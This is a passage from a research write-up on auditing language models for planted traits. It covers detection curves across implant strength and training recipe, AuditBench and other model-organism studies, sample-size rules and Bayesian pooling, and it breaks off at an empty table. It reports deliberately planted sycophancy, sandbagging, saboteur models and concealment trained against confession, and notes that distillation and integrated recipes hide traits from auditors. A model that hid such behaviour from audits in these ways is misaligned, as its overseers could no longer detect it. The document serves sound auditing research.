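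If the dip persists with more organisms, the measure of strength may be the wrong one for this test. In Lamerton and Roger's trigger-phrase experiment, for example, leakage fell late in training while the response to the phrase stayed at 100%. If an auditor didn't know the phrase, the detection rate would probably rise steadily with leakage but not with the response to the phrase.

X-ray inspectors have a similar problem, because a tight crack can disappear from the image if its angle to the beam changes by a few degrees. Xia and colleagues describe earlier work that combined the crack's dimensions, this angle and the equipment into a single measure, designed to rise steadily with detection. Researchers could look for an equivalent for model organisms, but they should choose it on one set of organisms and check it on another, because they could always find some measure that makes the curve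 look tidy on the first set.

The fall in detection rate may also be real. More training might, for instance, teach an organism to hide its flattery as well as to flatter more. Researchers could then fit separate rising and falling curves, as *Similar Response Dynamics Represent Opposite Behaviors and Rewards in the Frontal Cortex* does for animals' responses, using the same four-part formula for the rising side. With few organisms, reporting the flag rate for each band of strength is safer. A single detection limit would be misleading in either case, because a test that reaches 90% at 25 points might drop below 90% again at 60.

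### What exists for language models

No published study seems to have measured how a sycophancy test's detection rate changes with implant strength. Studies of model organisms have usually compared tests at one strength or left strength uncontrolled. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strengths of their organisms because a strongly expressed trait may be easier to detect.

The closest results come from tests for implants other than sycophancy. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) hid markers in training documents and tried to detect them in the trained model. The average detection signal rose steadily with the share of documents that contained markers. However, that share measures how much was planted rather than how strongly it affected the model, and the average signal doesn't show how often a test would flag a model.

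*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) comes closer to measuring a detection curve. It added vectors representing 821 concepts to models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed anything, so each model was its own detector. For the largest Llama model, the main results cover steering strengths from 7 to 10. The paper reports strengths from 3 to 6 in an appendix because the detection rate there was below 25% even at the best layer. Focusing on the stronger cases is sensible for studying how detection works, but a detection curve also needs the weak ones.

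Strength may also explain less than the formula suggests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at the same strength, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 55 of the concepts in at least 90% of trials and never detected 63. Xia and colleagues found something similar when five people each inspected images of 105 simulated cracks twice. Differences between the cracks accounted for most of the variation in detection, although differences between inspectors also mattered.

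If organisms vary this much, a detection curve describes an average that may fit no particular organism. The Department of Defense handbook shows how misleading such an average can be, using real inspections of four engine disks. Engineers got an a90/95 of 0.132 inches when they pooled the results as though the disks were alike, but 0.788 inches when they allowed for differences between disks, even though the average curve stayed the same. A series of blends from one organism, like those of Wang and colleagues, is equivalent to a single disk, so its curve could be very precise and still be a poor guide to other organisms.

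## How the training method changes detection at equal strength

A detection curve assumes that organisms with the same implant strength are equally likely to set off the test. The best evidence against this comes from Szablewski and colleagues, who used different recipes to train models with the same trait at matched strength, then compared how easily four tools could read the trait from the models' activations. They planted three traits, none of them sycophancy: a preference for Italian food, false beliefs about baking cakes, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

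### Seven recipes at matched strength

Szablewski and colleagues used seven recipes to plant the trait in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In six of them, they trained a finished chat model on demonstrations, synthetic documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each used either alone or mixed half and half with ordinary data. In the seventh, more realistic recipe, they repeated a full round of ordinary preference training but altered or added a small share of the examples (under 2.5%) to carry the trait. Across the two base models, with some repeated runs and an alternative set of submarine data, this produced 61 organisms.

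The first of the four tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The researchers ran 20 unrelated prompts through an organism and the model it came from, and gave the oracle the difference in activations. An AI investigator that didn't know the trait then tried to guess it from the oracle's descriptions. The second tool, the logit lens, translates activations directly into the words they make more likely. The third, the Jacobian lens, does the same but corrects for changes between layers. The fourth was steering with the difference in activations, to exaggerate whatever training had changed.

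The logit-lens results for the OLMo submarine organisms show how much the training method can matter. The last column gives the average share of probability that the lens assigned to trait-related words at the model's final layer.

| Recipe | Implant strength (points) | Probability on trait-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Built into ordinary preference training | 59.8 | 3.4% |
| Answer pairs, mixed with ordinary data | 56.8 | 9.5% |
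| Demonstrations, mixed with ordinary data | 55.9 | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations alone | 54.5 | 68.7% |
| Answer pairs alone | 54.2 | 20.8% |

The highest reading is 20 times the lowest, although the implant strengths differ by less than six points. Strength can't explain the gap, because the strongest organism has the lowest reading.

The matching was looser for Italian food. Those OLMo organisms ranged in strength from 6.2 to 11.5 points, so the strongest implant was almost twice as strong as the weakest. A six-point tolerance is small for a 55-point implant, but it is about as large as the weakest implant here.

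Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences between recipes either. The researchers trained the OLMo cake organisms with three different orderings of the data, and scores varied far less between orderings than between recipes. However, the tools generally detected the cake trait poorly, which limited how much the scores could vary.

No recipe was always the easiest to read, and the rankings changed with the trait, the tool and sometimes the base model. Mixing in ordinary data, which researchers often recommend for making organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, the trait became substantially harder to read in two, became substantially easier in two and stayed about the same in four. When the researchers generated new submarine examples from scratch, the organisms were generally harder to read at similar strength.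 A description of a recipe should therefore include the source of the planted data as well as the training method.

The training method can also affect tests that rely only on conversation. Szablewski and colleagues left the submarine organisms trained on synthetic documents out of their main comparison because an AI investigator could often detect the trait in the OLMo versions from answers to unrelated prompts. Those organisms were about as strong as the others on military questions, but the trait also appeared in 1% to 2% of their answers on other subjects.

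### Integrated and distilled organisms

Organisms with the trait built into ordinary preference training were among the hardest to interpret. They scored lowest or second-lowest with the oracle and with steering for nearly every trait and base model. Logit lens scores were less consistent, and were comparatively high for the Italian-food version.

Distillation made traits even harder to detect. The researchers used each organism as a teacher and trained a clean model from the other family on its answers. They also trained models on the answers of ordinary models instructed to show the trait, which brought the number of distilled organisms to 96. They reported results for 87, excluding one incoherent model and eight whose teachers they had already excluded.

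At matched strength, the investigator using the oracle identified the trait 41.1% of the time in the original organisms and 16.3% of the time in their students. The teacher's training method still affected how often the trait was identified.

| How the teacher learned the trait | Correct identifications in its students |
|---|---|
| Answer pairs | 5.6% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |

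Szablewski and colleagues suggest that planted data often has an unnatural style, which leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which show the trait in the teacher's usual style. This explanation is plausible, but distillation doesn't always hide a trait. The trait was relatively easy to detect in students of instructed models, though some also showed it more often on unrelated prompts.

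The investigator had to identify the trait, and the researchers didn't test clean models, so these percentages aren't hit rates. The researchers estimated chance agreement by checking guesses about one trait against the description of another, which gave at most 6.4%. They also didn't vary strength within a trait, so we can't tell from their results whether changing the recipe shifts the detection curve, makes it shallower or lowers its upper limit.

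### AuditBench by recipe

AuditBench includes sycophantic organisms, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match their strengths. Across tools, their auditing agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models trained on synthetic documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of runs on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training. The researchers planted and concealed the behaviour differently in the two groups, and its strength may also have differed, so we can't attribute the 29-point gap to any one of these factors.

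The tools' relative performance is more informative. On document-trained models, the best tool, which had organisms continue plain text, raised the success rate to 86.6% with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with the stronger. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. A difference in implant strength would probably help or hurt most tools together, so it doesn't easily explain why the best tool lost almost all its advantage.

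The format of the training data is a better explanation. Synthetic documents are plain text, so prompting an organism to continue plain text recreates the setting in which it learned about the behaviour. The tool may therefore be recovering the documents rather than detecting the behaviour, and it would have less to recover from a sycophantic model that was not trained on such documents.

The same was broadly true of Contextual Optimism, the planted tendency to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the auditing agent had these organisms write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. These messages led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained organism and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both with the weaker concealment. The technique worked with both training methods, but it still depended on the organism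 reproducing its training data.

### Damage that helps or hinders a test

Training recipes also differ in how much they damage a model. Wang and colleagues propose comparing an organism with its base model in several ways, as well as checking whether it shows the planted behaviour.

| Property | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | How often it appears with the trigger and without it |
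| Knowledge | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
| Chat quality | An AI judge's grades for ordinary conversations |
| Natural reasoning | Whether an AI judge can tell the organism's maths reasoning from the base model's |
| Natural activations | Whether the planted subject shows up in activations on unrelated text |

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 publicly available organisms that earlier researchers had trained to follow secret rules when recommending cars. The organisms kept 86% of the base model's chat quality but scored only 47% for natural reasoning, where 100% would mean the judge couldn't tell them from the base model. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules using answer pairs instead of sample answers, and recovered much of the loss.

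Adding ordinary conversations to the training data can cause damage of its own. When Wang and colleagues did this with their medical organisms, the reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons. The organisms picked up the style of the added conversations. With one dataset, bullet points appeared in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

Damage to a model can make a test look worse than it is by destroying evidence that an undamaged model would provide. The original car organisms had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and when Wang and colleagues asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reason. A test that questions models about their motives would fail on such an organism, even if it worked well on one that could still hold a conversation.

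General damage might also make activations harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' study and found that the logit lens tended to reveal the trait more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). If we treat the 19 organisms as independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the relationship is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

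Damage can also make a test look better than it is. In the cake organisms trained on synthetic documents, 22% to 25% of the words decoded from activation differences on unrelated web text concerned the planted subject. A tool could recognise these organisms from that trace without detecting any tendency to give bad baking advice. Similarly, an organism trained on documents about flattery could have flattery-related activations even on unrelated text, and a test might flag it for that reason alone.

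It's hard to correct for damage because its effect varies. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in medical organisms biased by a patient's race when their medical accuracy was better (a correlation of 0.49), but less in those biased by sex when their chat quality was better (−0.40). Something else about the training could have caused both the damage and the change in readability, so these correlations don't show that one caused the other.

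Wang and colleagues also had an AI agent audit all 163 medical organisms that showed their planted bias strongly enough. They measured each organism's verbalisation rate, which is how often it openly used the patient's age, race or sex in its written reasoning when it gave the biased answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the agent's success when the agent could only converse with the organism.

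That figure apparently pools three very different groups, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that organisms which state their bias are easier to catch. The average verbalisation rate was 79% for race, 44% for sex and 9% for age, and the agent's success followed the same order. If the groups did not overlap on either measure, the rank correlation would be about 0.88 even if verbalisation made no difference within any group. The result is consistent with written reasoning helping auditors, but other differences between the biases could also explain it.

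### Adding the recipe to the detection curve

If researchers ignore the recipe, they fit a single curve to organisms that may follow several. The simplest solution is to fit a separate curve for each recipe, but this requires enough organisms to estimate four quantities every time. A more economical model gives each recipe its own midpoint and keeps the other quantities the same:

P(flag | d, r) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + (d50_r/d)^b)

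Here d50_r is the midpoint for recipe r. With five recipes, this model has eight quantities to estimate instead of 20.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has a midpoint of 5 points for organisms trained on documents and 20 points for those trained on answer pairs. The other values are the same as in the earlier example (g = 0.05, l = 0.02 and b = 2).

| Implant strength (points) | Documents | Answer pairs | Average |
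|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 10% | 31% |
| 10 | 79% | 24% | 52% |
| 20 | 93% | 52% | 72% |
| 40 | 97% | 79% | 88% |

The average rises more slowly than either curve around its own midpoint, so a pooled fit would make the test appear to respond less sharply to strength than it does. It would also hide a large difference in the detection limit. The average reaches 90% at about 46 points, but the test reaches that rate at 16 points for documents and 65 for answer pairs. At 46 points, the test would still miss 17% of the organisms trained on answer pairs.

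Researchers who want to generalise beyond the recipes they tried can treat the midpoints as a sample from a wider population. They commonly assume that the logarithms of the midpoints follow a normal distribution and estimate its standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.7 would mean that a typical recipe roughly doubles or halves the midpoint. This estimate is very imprecise with only a few recipes. With three, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to six times it, even if researchers knew each midpoint exactly.

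Using the same g, l and b for every recipe is a simplification that researchers need to check. Recipes could produce different false-alarm rates, so each one needs its own neutral fine-tunes. A recipe might also create organisms that the test misses at any strength, which would raise l rather than move the midpoint. The recipe effect can differ between tests, as it did for AuditBench's tools, so researchers can't estimate it with one test and apply it to another.

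The analysis can separate the effect of recipe from the effect of strength only if the recipes overlap in strength. If all the weak organisms came from answer pairs and all the strong ones from documents, a low detection rate on the weak organisms could be due to either their recipe or their strength. Researchers should make weak and strong versions with every recipe, and blending each organism with its base model is an easy way to do this. For masked organisms, researchers should also vary the method used to remove the visible sycophancy, since AuditBench's results suggest that this method can affect detection too.

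Researchers should report the range across recipes as well as the average. For the invented test, they would report detection limits of 16 points for documents and 65 points for answer pairs alongside the pooled figure of 46. A developer who doesn't know which recipe best resembles ordinary training would be safer relying on the limit of 65, though an untested recipe could have a higher one.

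## How many organisms are needed

Many published audits test too few models to estimate an overall hit rate precisely, let alone a separate one for each training recipe. Treutlein and colleagues caught all three of Anthropic's saboteur models, but that result is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. They raised no false alarms on two benign models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 84%.

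### Exact intervals for small audits

Both ranges are 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. They exclude a low hit rate only if a test with that rate would do this well less than 2.5% of the time. A test that catches 29% of organisms would catch three in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.29³), so the interval starts at 29%. If a test catches all n organisms, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n). If it flags none of n clean models, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The thousands of conversations in Anthropic's audit don't narrow either interval, because they led to only five verdicts.

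In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditing team caught one of two sandbaggers, which gives an interval of 1% to 99% for the detection rate. Taylor and colleagues state that they can't estimate detection rates or offer statistical guarantees from ten models and one auditing team. The ten include the decoys and five models from a practice game. Using only one team is a separate limitation, because a second team might have made different mistakes on the same models.

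The usual formula for error bars would make these results look conclusive. It assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution and puts the 95% interval at

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

When every result is the same, the square root is zero and the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using this formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the paper's simulations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) found that intervals from a similar formula contained the true value about 91% of the time in simulated audits of 50 benchmark questions, most of which showed no effect.

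Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Both are narrower than the exact interval.

| Method | 3 hits in 3 organisms | 0 false alarms in 2 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact | 29% to 100% | 0% to 84% |
| Wilson | 44% to 100% | 0% to 66% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 40% to 99% | 1% to 71% |

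Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide, and on average they are right. Their main simulations drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100% and measured how often each interval contained the true rate, averaged over all the draws. A developer relying on a safety test also needs protection in the unlucky cases. If the true hit rate were 43%, a test would still catch three organisms out of three 8% of the time, and the Wilson interval would then wrongly exclude the true rate. The exact interval keeps its guarantee at every true rate, so it is the better choice for claiming that a test is good enough. The other two are fine for describing results.

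### Twenty-nine organisms and 59 clean models

To establish with 95% confidence that a test's hit rate is above 90%, researchers need at least 29 organisms, and the test must catch all of them. This claim requires only a lower limit, so the whole 5% risk of error can go on one side. A test with a hit rate of exactly 90% would catch 28 out of 28 organisms 5.2% of the time, which is just over that limit, and 29 out of 29 only 4.7% of the time. By the same reasoning, establishing a false-alarm rate below 5% requires at least 59 clean models, with none flagged.

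Each error raises the number required.

| Errors observed | Organisms needed to show a hit rate above 90% | Clean models needed to show a false-alarm rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

Researchers must choose one row in advance. Suppose they start with 29 organisms, extend the trial to 46 after one miss, and extend it again to 61 after two. A test whose true hit rate is exactly 90% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

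These are minimum numbers, and a good test can easily fail to get the perfect score they require. A test with a true hit rate of 95% would catch all 29 organisms only 23% of the time. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would clear all 59 clean models only 30% of the time. Researchers who expect an occasional error should plan for one of the lower rows.

Only eight of AuditBench's 56 Llama-based organisms have one of its two sycophantic behaviours, Defer-To-Users and Flattery. A test that caught all eight would establish only that its hit rate is above 69%. Catching the matching Qwen-based organisms as well would raise that lower limit to 83%, but the Defer-To-Users and Flattery organisms that Kane and colleagues checked in that set were too weak to pass their screen. Each of the four training configurations has 14 organisms, so even a perfect score on one configuration would leave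 the lower limit at 81%.

The rule of 29 also assumes that the organisms are independent examples of the kind of model the claim is about. Twenty-nine blends of one organism would not be independent, and 29 organisms with an implant strength of 60 points would not support a claim about models at 15 points.

### Why repeated runs do not replace organisms

Running a test again is much cheaper than training another organism, so researchers often report many runs on a few models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A test of organisms likewise has one hit rate on the organisms tested and another on the wider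 population of similar organisms. With enough runs, researchers can measure the hit rate on the tested organisms as precisely as they like, but a developer needs to know the rate for the wider population.

The value of extra runs depends on r, the correlation between the results of runs on the same organism. If r is 0, every organism has the same chance of being caught on each run, so another run on the same organism is as informative as a run on a new one. If r is 1, the test always catches some organisms and always misses the others, so a second run adds no information.

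Two sets of results with the same average can have very different correlations. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report by Keller and colleagues, gives an example from a reasoning benchmark. The models averaged about 83% on both questions about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy results, the table results varied less when the same question was repeated and more from one question to another. Repeating a table question would therefore be less informative than repeating a fallacy question.

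Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs per organism. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would provide the same precision. The AuditBench agent made 16 runs on each of 56 organisms with each tool, or 896 runs per tool. Assuming r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 896 runs give about as much precision as 105 independent runs.

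| Assumed r | Independent runs equivalent to 896 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 896 |
| 0.1 | 358 |
| 0.5 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 62 |
| 1 | 56 |

More runs on the same 56 organisms would hardly help. As m grows, the equivalent number approaches but never exceeds the number of organisms divided by r, which is 112 when r is 0.5.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well the formula predicts the precision of real language-model evaluations. One set of maths problems was made by filling templates with different names and numbers. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, so the formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. The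 actual factor was 3.5 on problems not used to estimate the correlation.

The gap arose because the comparison set included a large share of all the available templates, which made its average unusually steady. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact. Researchers will rarely face the same problem when generalising to all the organisms someone might train, since no study includes a large share of those.

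To account for clustering, researchers sometimes resample whole organisms with replacement and measure how much the result varies. This method, called the cluster bootstrap, fails when there are few clusters because the sample contains too little information about how clusters differ. Qiu tested it on programming tasks grouped by software repository. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one repository. An audit with two or three organisms has a similar problem.

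*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead uses statistical models to get more information from a few repeated trials of one fixed AI system. This could help researchers estimate how often a test flags a particular organism without many runs, but not predict how the next organism will differ.

Testing every organism on the same prompts creates a similar limit, which training more organisms doesn't remove. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 benchmark questions into the training of four small models and measured how much of the benefit carried over to reworded questions. With one training run per model, they estimated that 77% carried over. After three more runs per model, the estimate was 76% and its uncertainty interval was no narrower, because every run used the same questions. To learn how a 20-prompt sycophancy test would perform with 20 different prompts, researchers have to vary the prompts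 as well as the organisms.

### Forty-one successes from four organisms

With the Petri transcripts, the AuditBench agent identified Defer-To-Users in 41 of 64 runs, which came from four organisms with 16 runs each. If the runs were independent, the exact interval for the success rate would be 51% to 76%. With r at 0.5, the 64 runs carry only as much information as about 7.5 independent runs, and the Wilson interval is 31% to 88%.

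Even that interval assumes that r is known, and four organisms are too few to estimate it reliably. A simpler approach is to count an organism as caught if more than half its runs succeed. Depending on how the 41 successes are spread across the organisms, the agent could have caught two, three or all four. The exact interval is 7% to 93% for two out of four, and 40% to 100% for four out of four.

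The agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 of 64 without them. That difference looks overwhelming if each run counts separately. If each organism counts once, the strongest possible result is that the transcripts helped on all four. Even if the transcripts had no effect, the success rate would change in the same direction on all four organisms, for better or worse, one time in eight. Researchers would need at least six organisms, all with changes in the same direction, to get below the usual 5% threshold.

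The four organisms also share a single behaviour, deference, so the agent's success rate at recognising other forms of sycophancy could be quite different. Two of the four were among 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools, which tends to make results look better than they would on new models. This bias is probably small for Petri, which ran with its default instructions, but it could be larger for tools that the researchers tuned.

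### Telling two tests apart

Comparing two tests usually takes more organisms than showing that one of them works. The required number depends on the power of the comparison, which is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If each test has its own group of organisms, the number per group is approximately:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

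Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. The factor 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. The formula uses a normal approximation, so the last column of the table shows roughly how many organisms would be needed with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative and suits small samples.

| True hit rates | Organisms per group | Organisms per group with Fisher's test |
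|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 25 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 72 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 219 |

Distinguishing a 90% hit rate from a 70% one takes about 124 organisms in all, more than twice as many as AuditBench's Llama set contains. An audit with ten organisms per group could reliably detect only very large differences.

Researchers can use far fewer organisms by trying both tests on the same ones. Only organisms that one test catches and the other misses then help to decide which test is better, and McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the tests have hit rates of 90% and 70%, with 22% of organisms caught only by the first and 2% only by the second. About 45 organisms would then be enough, instead of the 124 needed with separate groups. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 65 would be needed, still about half as many as with separate groups.

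Another kind of pairing matches each organism with a clean twin that has the same base model, training procedure and order of training data but lacks the planted trait. Quirks that the two share cancel out when researchers subtract one score from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 5 and the planted trait raises the score by 4 points. With unrelated models, researchers would need about 26 organisms and 26 clean models. If twins' scores have a correlation of 0.7, about ten pairs would be enough.

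Opoku and Banahene used this design to check whether their audit could detect leaked benchmark questions. They trained small models from two families with ten random seeds. For each seed, they trained one version on the leaked questions and another on similar ones. They counted each trained model, not each question, as one observation.

| Model family | Average effect of the leak (points) | 95% interval | Seeds with a positive effect |
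|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 2.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.3 | −1.8 to 10.4 | 7 of 10 |

The larger effect could not be confirmed because scores in the Qwen family varied about four times as much between training runs. With that much variation, 80% power would have required about 33 pairs. Ten pairs may therefore be plenty for one base model and far too few for another, and researchers won't know which until they have trained a few pairs.

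Comparing twins doesn't make the error rate estimates more precise, so the rules of 29 and 59 still apply to any claim about how often the test is wrong.

### Splitting a budget between organisms and runs

For a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between more organisms and more runs on each. If the aim is to estimate how often a single run flags an organism, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

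(r + (1 − r)/m) / n

where n is the number of organisms. Extra runs reduce only the second term in the brackets, whereas extra organisms reduce the whole expression. The total cost is n × (cost of an organism + m × cost of a run). Minimising the variance for a given cost gives:

runs per organism = √((cost of an organism / cost of a run) × (1 − r)/r)

If making an organism takes as many resources as 100 runs and r is 0.5, the best number of runs per organism is √(100 × 1), or 10. If r is 0.1, it rises to 30, because repeated runs on the same organism then add more new information. If r is 0.9, it falls to about 3.

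Suppose the budget is equal to the cost of 5,500 runs, with an organism costing 100 runs and r at 0.5.

| Runs per organism | Organisms | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 53 | 159 | 80 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 91 |
| 20 | 45 | 900 | 86 |
| 50 | 36 | 1,800 | 71 |
| 100 | 27 | 2,700 | 53 |

The result hardly changes between about 5 and 20 runs, so researchers don't need an accurate value of r. If in doubt, they should choose fewer runs and train more organisms, because extra organisms also let them cover more recipes and implant strengths.

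Blends of an existing organism with its base model cost little to make, but they don't count as independent organisms, so the formula should use the cost of training a separate organism.

The formula also assumes that the developer will act on the result of a single run. If the developer instead plans to run the test five times on a production model and flag the model when at least three runs are positive, researchers should apply the same rule to every organism and count its five runs as one verdict.

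A pilot study can provide an estimate of r, but a reliable pilot may be larger than many whole audits. When Qiu used six original maths questions as a pilot, the predicted loss of precision was usually between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 questions, the range narrowed to between 11% too low and 16% too high. Qiu therefore recommends at least 15 independent sources, which for a sycophancy test would mean at least 15 organisms.

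Researchers can use results from earlier studies instead of running a pilot. On the programming benchmark, Qiu used the published results of three AI systems to predict the precision for a typical new system to within about 1%, although the prediction could be 11% too low or 13% too high depending on which three were chosen. Researchers could similarly estimate r from AuditBench's results for individual organisms. But the correlation varied about tenfold between AI systems on the programming benchmark, so a value taken from one test may be wrong for another.

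The right groups for calculating r also depend on how the sample is chosen. Qiu grouped a set of maths problems by subject and difficulty, and the design effect fitted the results well. But the extra variation disappeared once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. An r calculated across all of AuditBench will include differences between behaviours as well as between organisms, so researchers should calculate r within behaviours if their experiment fixes the number of organisms with each behaviour.

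### Pooling across behaviours and recipes

A study might have 56 organisms but only four with any one behaviour. Analysing each behaviour separately gives very wide intervals, while combining them all assumes that every behaviour is equally easy to detect. A hierarchical model offers a compromise called partial pooling. It estimates a rate for each behaviour but pulls it towards the overall average, more strongly when the behaviour has few organisms.

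A simple version for a sycophancy test would be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + behaviour effect + recipe effect + organism effect

Here p is the chance that a run flags the organism. The behaviour, recipe and organism effects each come from a distribution with an average of zero and an unknown spread, which the analysis estimates along with everything else. The analysis pools the behaviours almost completely if they differ little and keeps them nearly separate if they differ greatly.

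Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide software for models of this kind and recommend such models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The models can also keep the subject with the most questions from dominating the overall score. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two subjects' scores. A laboratory with 40 organisms that flatter and five that defer could use the same method to stop flattery from dominating its overall hit rate.

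AuditBench has only one Llama organism for each combination of behaviour and training configuration, so some effects cannot be separated. If the agent keeps missing the Flattery model from one configuration, the cause could be an accident of that training run, or that configuration might always hide flattery well. Training a second organism on the same data with a different random seed would help to distinguish these two explanations.

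Pooling can also hide opposite effects. The Petri transcripts raised the agent's successes on Defer-To-Users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on Animal Welfare, a planted tendency to withhold information that might lead to animals being harmed. Across both behaviours, the agent succeeded in 77 of 128 runs without the transcripts and 78 with them. A researcher who estimated a single Petri effect for all behaviours would conclude that it made no difference. Researchers need to let a tool's effect vary between behaviours, which adds another spread to estimate.

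With few organisms, the estimated spreads depend heavily on the prior, which is what the researchers assume before seeing the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test catches 4, 3 and 1 out of four organisms with three different behaviours, and that the average hit rate across behaviours is known to be 70%. A common form of partial pooling estimates the hit rate for a behaviour as

(hits + 0.7d) / (organisms + d)

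The estimate is the rate researchers would get if they had seen d more organisms with that behaviour and caught 70% of them. A large d means behaviours differ little. The table shows the estimate for the third behaviour, where researchers caught one organism in four.

| d | Typical difference of a behaviour from the average (points) | Estimated hit rate for the third behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | 2 | 70% |
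| 6 | 17 | 52% |
| 1 | 32 | 34% |
| No pooling | – | 25% |

The results don't establish which row is right, because the observed hits are only about 1.5 times as probable under the most favourable of the three values of d as under the least favourable. Whether we estimate that the test detects 34% or 70% of organisms with the third behaviour therefore depends almost entirely on the prior.

Published priors differ about as widely as the rows of this table. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which subjects differ by around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2 points near a 70% hit rate, as in the first row. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior for groups of related questions in which d averages 1, as in the last row with pooling. Neither prior was meant for organisms. Luettgau and colleagues had thousands of answers per subject, which easily outweighed their prior,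 but four organisms per behaviour would not be enough to do so.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking a prior by simulating results from it and asking whether they look plausible. The first row implies that nearly all behaviours have hit rates between 66% and 74%, which is implausible given that AuditBench's default agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on one behaviour and 17 of 64 on another. Earlier audits are therefore a good source of priors if they used a similar test and a similar definition of success.

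Partial pooling can turn an uncertain result into a reassuring one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested whether an effect was small enough to ignore in nine groups of results. When the groups were analysed separately, six met the criterion and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine met it. This may well have been correct, since the groups had much in common. In a sycophancy test, though, the behaviour with one hit in four might be the one that the test can't detect, and pooling would raise its estimated hit rate because the test works on other behaviours.

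Researchers disagree about whether to use Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses conventional intervals but acknowledges that Bayesian methods allow more principled inference in small studies. In a sycophancy test, a hierarchical Bayesian model makes good use of scarce organisms when researchers want to compare recipes or decide what to train next. The exact interval for a single behaviour is safer for claiming that the test catches at least 90% of organisms with that behaviour, because it uses no data from other behaviours. Researchers who publish a pooled estimate should also give the raw counts for each behaviour and repeat the analysis with a much wider prior on the differences between behaviours.

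## Setting the threshold and reading a verdict

Many tests produce a score, and researchers have to choose the threshold at which the test flags a model. Lowering the threshold catches more organisms but also flags more clean models. In the earlier invented example, clean models averaged 20, organisms with an implant strength of 20 points averaged 30, and both groups had a standard deviation of 5.

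| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
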